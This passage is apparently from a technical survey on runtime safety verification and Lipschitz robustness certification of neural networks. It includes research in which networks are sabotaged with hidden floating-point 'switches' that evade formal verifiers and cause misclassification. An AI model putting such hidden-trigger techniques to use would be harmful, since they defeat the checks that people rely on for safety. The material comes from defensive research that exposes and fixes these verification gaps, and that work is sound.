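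A more reliable design checks before each step that the backup controller would still work. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) compares several methods that do this. One of them, model predictive shielding, simulates running the normal controller for one more period and then switching to the backup. It allows that period only if the simulated system stays safe throughout and ends in a set of states where the backup can keep it indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still keep the system safe.

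This can be overcautious, because it tests the backup rather than what the normal controller would do. Suppose the car is 39 m from the obstacle and its normal controller is about to steer around it. Braking now would fail, so shielding rejects the plan, even though the car would pass safely. The gatekeeper method also tries later switching times. It accepts the plan if the simulation shows that the car can pass the obstacle and then brake. This relies on the simulation predicting the steering correctly. If no new plan passes, the car continues with the last approved plan, which already ends in a safe fallback. According to *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025), this keeps the system safe indefinitely if it starts with a valid plan. A late check is then harmless too, as long as the system keeps following the approved plan.

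*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a neural controller that proposes a sequence of future control inputs. At every step, a program simulates the proposal and accepts it if it satisfies all constraints and its objective value is no higher than the stored plan's, within a small tolerance. Otherwise the system follows the stored plan, which is the previous plan with its first input removed and a known safe input added at the end. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly trained, because the program checks each proposal instead of verifying the network. In tests on four simulated systems, the program accepted between 97.2% and 99.1% of proposals. Simulating a single trajectory takes much less computation than bounding a set of them, but the guarantee assumes an exact model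 and no disturbances.

### Other checks during operation

Another way to meet the deadline is to do the slow calculations before deployment. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calculates in advance the states from which each of several backup controllers can recover a mobile robot. While the robot drives, a program combines these results for the current situation and chooses a controller. A decision takes 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which is less than 10% of the control period but almost 150 times the average. If the satellite monitor's times varied as much, an average of 4 ms would mean that some checks took 0.6 s, six times the control interval.

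Faster hardware can also allow more of the calculation to run during operation. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) use a graphics processor to bound the future states of robots, including robots whose controller and motion model are both neural networks. For six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, computing bounds for the next 2 s took 0.20 s. By the timing theorem, a monitor that ran one such calculation after another could give about 1.6 s of warning. Shen and Chou use the bounds for planning, and their planner penalizes unsafe plans but does not automatically reject them, so a safety monitor would need an additional test.

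All these lookahead methods depend on a model of the system. If a thruster is stronger than the model allows, the satellite can leave the cone that the proof covers. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for systems that behave partly at random. Its monitor looks for statistical evidence from the real system that the certificate is wrong. It works like a gambler who bets against the certificate, starting with a stake of 1. If the certificate is right, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 and raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

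In one of their examples, a robot climbs a hill, and its certificate is valid if it slips back on no more than a quarter of its steps on average. A monitor that always bets everything multiplies its money by 1.75 after a slip and by 0.75 after a forward step. If the robot actually slips half the time, the money typically reaches 20 after about 22 steps. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies a similar test to learned barrier functions, and its monitor can store the observed trajectories for retraining. These alarms come only after the system has departed from its model for some time, so they can't replace verifying ahead of the system.

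## Fresh certificates for every input, and the effect of rounding (2025 to 2026)

Reusing results saves work only if consecutive inputs are similar. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that if a network is trained to have a small, known Lipschitz constant, each input can get its own proof of local robustness, whether or not it resembles the previous one. Each proof takes only as much computation as running the network once.

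The proof uses the same Lipschitz margin as Wei and Liu's test between time steps, but measured from the current input. Suppose the scores have Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm, and the winning class leads its closest rival by m. The slack is then m, and the dual norm of the coefficients 1 and −1 is √2, so the class can't change while the input moves by less than

r = m / (√2 · L).

For example, if L = 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.4, then r = 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. At that distance, the highest score could fall by 0.25 and the second-highest could rise by 0.25, so that they tie at 0.65. If the input is a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, changing all of them by 1/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of √3072/255, or about 0.217, so the certificate covers every such change.

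The system stores no branches, margins or reference steps, so it can't measure a distance from the wrong reference step. A sharp edge moving across the picture requires no extra computation. Each check takes about the same time, which makes deadlines much easier to plan for. If r is smaller than the sensor noise, the system has no proof for that step and needs its fallback.

### What the network gives up

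In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually so large that r is close to zero. A tighter bound alone isn't enough, because ordinary training doesn't push the decision boundary away from the data. Engineers have to design and train the network for certification.

Most designs use layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. The product of the layers' constants is then at most 1 for any number of layers. Training must also favour a large lead for the correct class. An early method, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), adds √2 · c · L to every score except the correct one, where c is the desired radius. With L = 1 and c = 36/255, this adds about 0.2, so the correct class must lead by more than that to keep the highest score. The trained network is a compromise between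 an expressive but very uneven function and a constant one, which is perfectly robust because its output never changes.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this kind with up to 2 billion parameters. The radii below are Euclidean, and the training data for the CIFAR networks included synthetic images.

| Test images | Radius | Classified correctly | Correct and certified |
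|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 72/255 | 63.6% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 80% of ImageNet images correctly, so the loss of accuracy on ImageNet is severe. The trade-off looks better on small images. The specification in the competition's CIFAR100 benchmark allows every number in the image to change by up to 1/255. Covering it takes a radius of 0.217, which is less than 72/255 (about 0.282). A single run therefore gives both a correct answer and a proof of that specification for 39.2% of the CIFAR-100 test images. α,β-CROWN took at least 2.4 s per proof, though on other networks and only on images that a simple method couldn't verify.

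The certificate also covers only a ball around one input, whereas a general verifier can cover a whole region of flight situations, as in ACAS Xu. Like any proof of local robustness, it shows that the class is stable but doesn't show that it is correct. It also isn't available for every design, because the attention layers in transformers multiply the input by itself, so their slope has no upper limit. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for these layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

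Randomised smoothing also certifies each input separately, and it works with any classifier. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. But Hu and colleagues say it needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and its guarantee is only probabilistic.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Comparing a lead with a threshold takes only a few lines of code, but a mistake in them can make every certificate worthless. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three such mistakes in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues:

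- To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10^−9 to a vector's length before dividing by it. With very small weights, this made the computed Lipschitz constant too small. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which left its real Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The program then reported 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correct and robust at a radius of 1.58. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of them.
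- If all the scores were equal, the program certified the output at any radius, although a tie is exactly where the class can change.
- With extremely small weights, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant 0, and the program certified everything.

The earlier program also estimated each layer's norm (the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector) with a method that approaches the true value from below. An estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large.

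Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal description of what it should do. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, every input within ε of the one that produced it gets the same class. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms.

Their program uses Gram iteration to approach each norm from above. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the norm, and repeats this several times. It then computes the square root of the sum of the resulting matrix's squared entries, which is never less than that matrix's norm, and takes repeated square roots to undo the earlier squaring. For a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the norm is 2, and the bound falls from 2.236 before any iterations to 2.031 after one and 2.001 after two.

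The program multiplies the norms of all layers except the last. For each pair of classes, it then multiplies this product by the length of the difference between their rows in the last layer, which gives a constant for that pair. The lead has to exceed this constant times ε. The constants are never larger than √2 times the product of all the norms, and they're often smaller.

Certifying an output takes about 8 ms, including reading and printing text, so it fits easily into a period of 0.1 s. Calculating the constants beforehand took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The program certified 95.74% of digit images at a radius of 0.3, and attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be robust. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.7% of images correctly, and the program certified 46.12% at a radius of 0.141. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks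 without bias terms.

### When the deployed program rounds

Tobler and colleagues proved their result for a network that calculates with real numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1 at either precision.

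Engineers often can't tell in what order a deployed network adds numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that different ways of speeding up convolutions give different outputs, and that ONNX, a common file format for networks, doesn't record enough detail to determine which one is used. The order can also vary between runs on the same machine, because parallel processors finish their parts of a sum at different times.

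Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish bounding a network's output in real-number arithmetic from bounding every output the deployed program can return. They prove that interval bounds calculated in one order can miss a result that another order produces, even if the verifier rounds every bound outwards. For example, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then adding 2^53, then subtracting 2^53 gives exactly 512, and interval bounds calculated in that order are also exactly 512. But a program that starts with 2^53 loses each added 1 to rounding, so it returns 0 after subtracting 2^53.

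They hid sums like this in a digit classifier to act as switches. The network classified 98.11% of images correctly in the expected environment, but only 0.11% when a switch was triggered. One version, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them ten at a time.

They then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the sabotaged networks. None detected a switch triggered by a change of precision, or the hardest of three switches triggered by the order of addition. Six missed the second hardest, and all ten detected the easiest. The hardest switch was never triggered in the eight environments they tested, but the verifiers could not rule out that it would be triggered elsewhere.

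An attacker built these networks, so the tests don't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on the three networks from the Dafny work. It found false certificates for all three, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At the usual radii, a search around every certified test image found no false certificates.

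Murray sabotaged the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. The Lipschitz constants stay the same, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors remain in the scores after the subtraction. The network still classified 98.33% of images correctly, and the verified certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes gave 204 false certificates on clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates.

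### A certificate that allows for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray keeps the constant of the real-number network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let K be the constant for the lead over a particular rival, E1 a bound on the error in the computed lead at the current input, and E2 a bound on that error anywhere within ε. The computed lead m passes if

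m − K · ε − E1 − E2 > 0.

The real lead at the current input is at least m − E1. At any input within ε, the real lead is smaller by at most K · ε, and the computed lead is below the real one by at most E2. With m = 0.5, K · ε = 0.45 and both errors at most 0.02, the remaining lead is at least 0.01, so the certificate holds. If each error could be 0.03, the certificate would fail.

Murray bounds the rounding errors layer by layer. The bound for each layer's sum of products holds for any order of addition, which removes one of the problems that Szász and colleagues exploit. The new check rejected every false certificate Murray had found. The table gives the share of test images certified, whether or not the predicted class is correct.

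| Network | Real arithmetic | Worst-case error bounds | Bounds tightened by a 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while K · ε grows only with the radius. The norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times the radius at which Murray certified it. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which many devices use for speed.

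A check takes 2 to 16 ms on a laptop. Murray intends the extra 64-bit run for testing before deployment, but it takes 14 ms per image for CIFAR-10, so it would also fit into a period of 0.1 s. Calculating the norms for that network now takes 19.5 s instead of 19 hours, but this is still 195 periods, which is too slow for a network whose weights change at every step.

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that runs the checks is unverified Python. The theory also does not cover fused operations or hardware-specific methods.

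Rounding also affected the rules of VNN-COMP 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a specification only within a tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a specification under the rules while another correctly refuted it. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the specification only when an error of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that claimed a proof, so two tools can still earn full points for opposite answers. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that it can't settle such borderline cases independently of the software used.

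### Rounding in reuse tests

If an input set passes a margin or containment test by less than the possible rounding error, passing doesn't prove that the outputs stay within their limits. Suppose an output limit has a slack of 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 3, so the true margin is 1/3. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.33333334, which is slightly larger. An input at exactly that distance passes the test, but its output could exceed the limit by about 0.00000003. The error can be much larger in networks like Murray's sabotaged ones.

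A small safety allowance solves this. Let s be the slack in the old proof and E a bound on how far rounding can move c · y, the combination of outputs that the limit restricts. The earlier Lipschitz test then becomes

d ≤ (s − E) / (L · ‖c‖*).

The program rounds the distance up and the right-hand side down. In the running example, s and L are both 2, so E = 0.001 reduces the margin from 1 to 0.9995. The input set [−6, 3] no longer passes, because its distance is exactly 1. Recomputing the branch doesn't help, because its upper bound equals the limit of 12, and the deployed network might return slightly more than that.

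E must hold for the new inputs as well as the old ones, so the verifier should calculate it for the largest region the margin can reach. The formula subtracts E once because it assumes the old proof bounds the real-number outputs. If the slack comes from an output that the deployed network computed, the verifier needs a second allowance, as in Murray's check.

Comparing two stored numbers involves no rounding, so a containment test between boxes is reliable if the boxes' edges are correct. But a program usually computes those edges by adding ε to a measurement and subtracting ε from it. If a result rounds inwards, the box leaves out inputs that can occur, so the program should round lower edges down and upper edges up. For sets stored at inner layers, the verifier can reason entirely about the real-number network, with outward rounding, and subtract E once at the output limit.

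The rounding allowance is valid only for the arithmetic it describes. With Murray's bounds, a stored result remains valid if the order of addition changes, but not if the network switches from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. A verifier that follows one particular order has to discard its results if the order changes, and a different batch size may be enough to change it. Each stored result therefore needs a record of the precision, hardware, software version and batch size it assumes. Even when all of these match, the order may vary if the processor schedules its work differently from run to run. Some software forces a fixed order, but *TAO* (2025) notes that this reduces speed and takes engineering effort.
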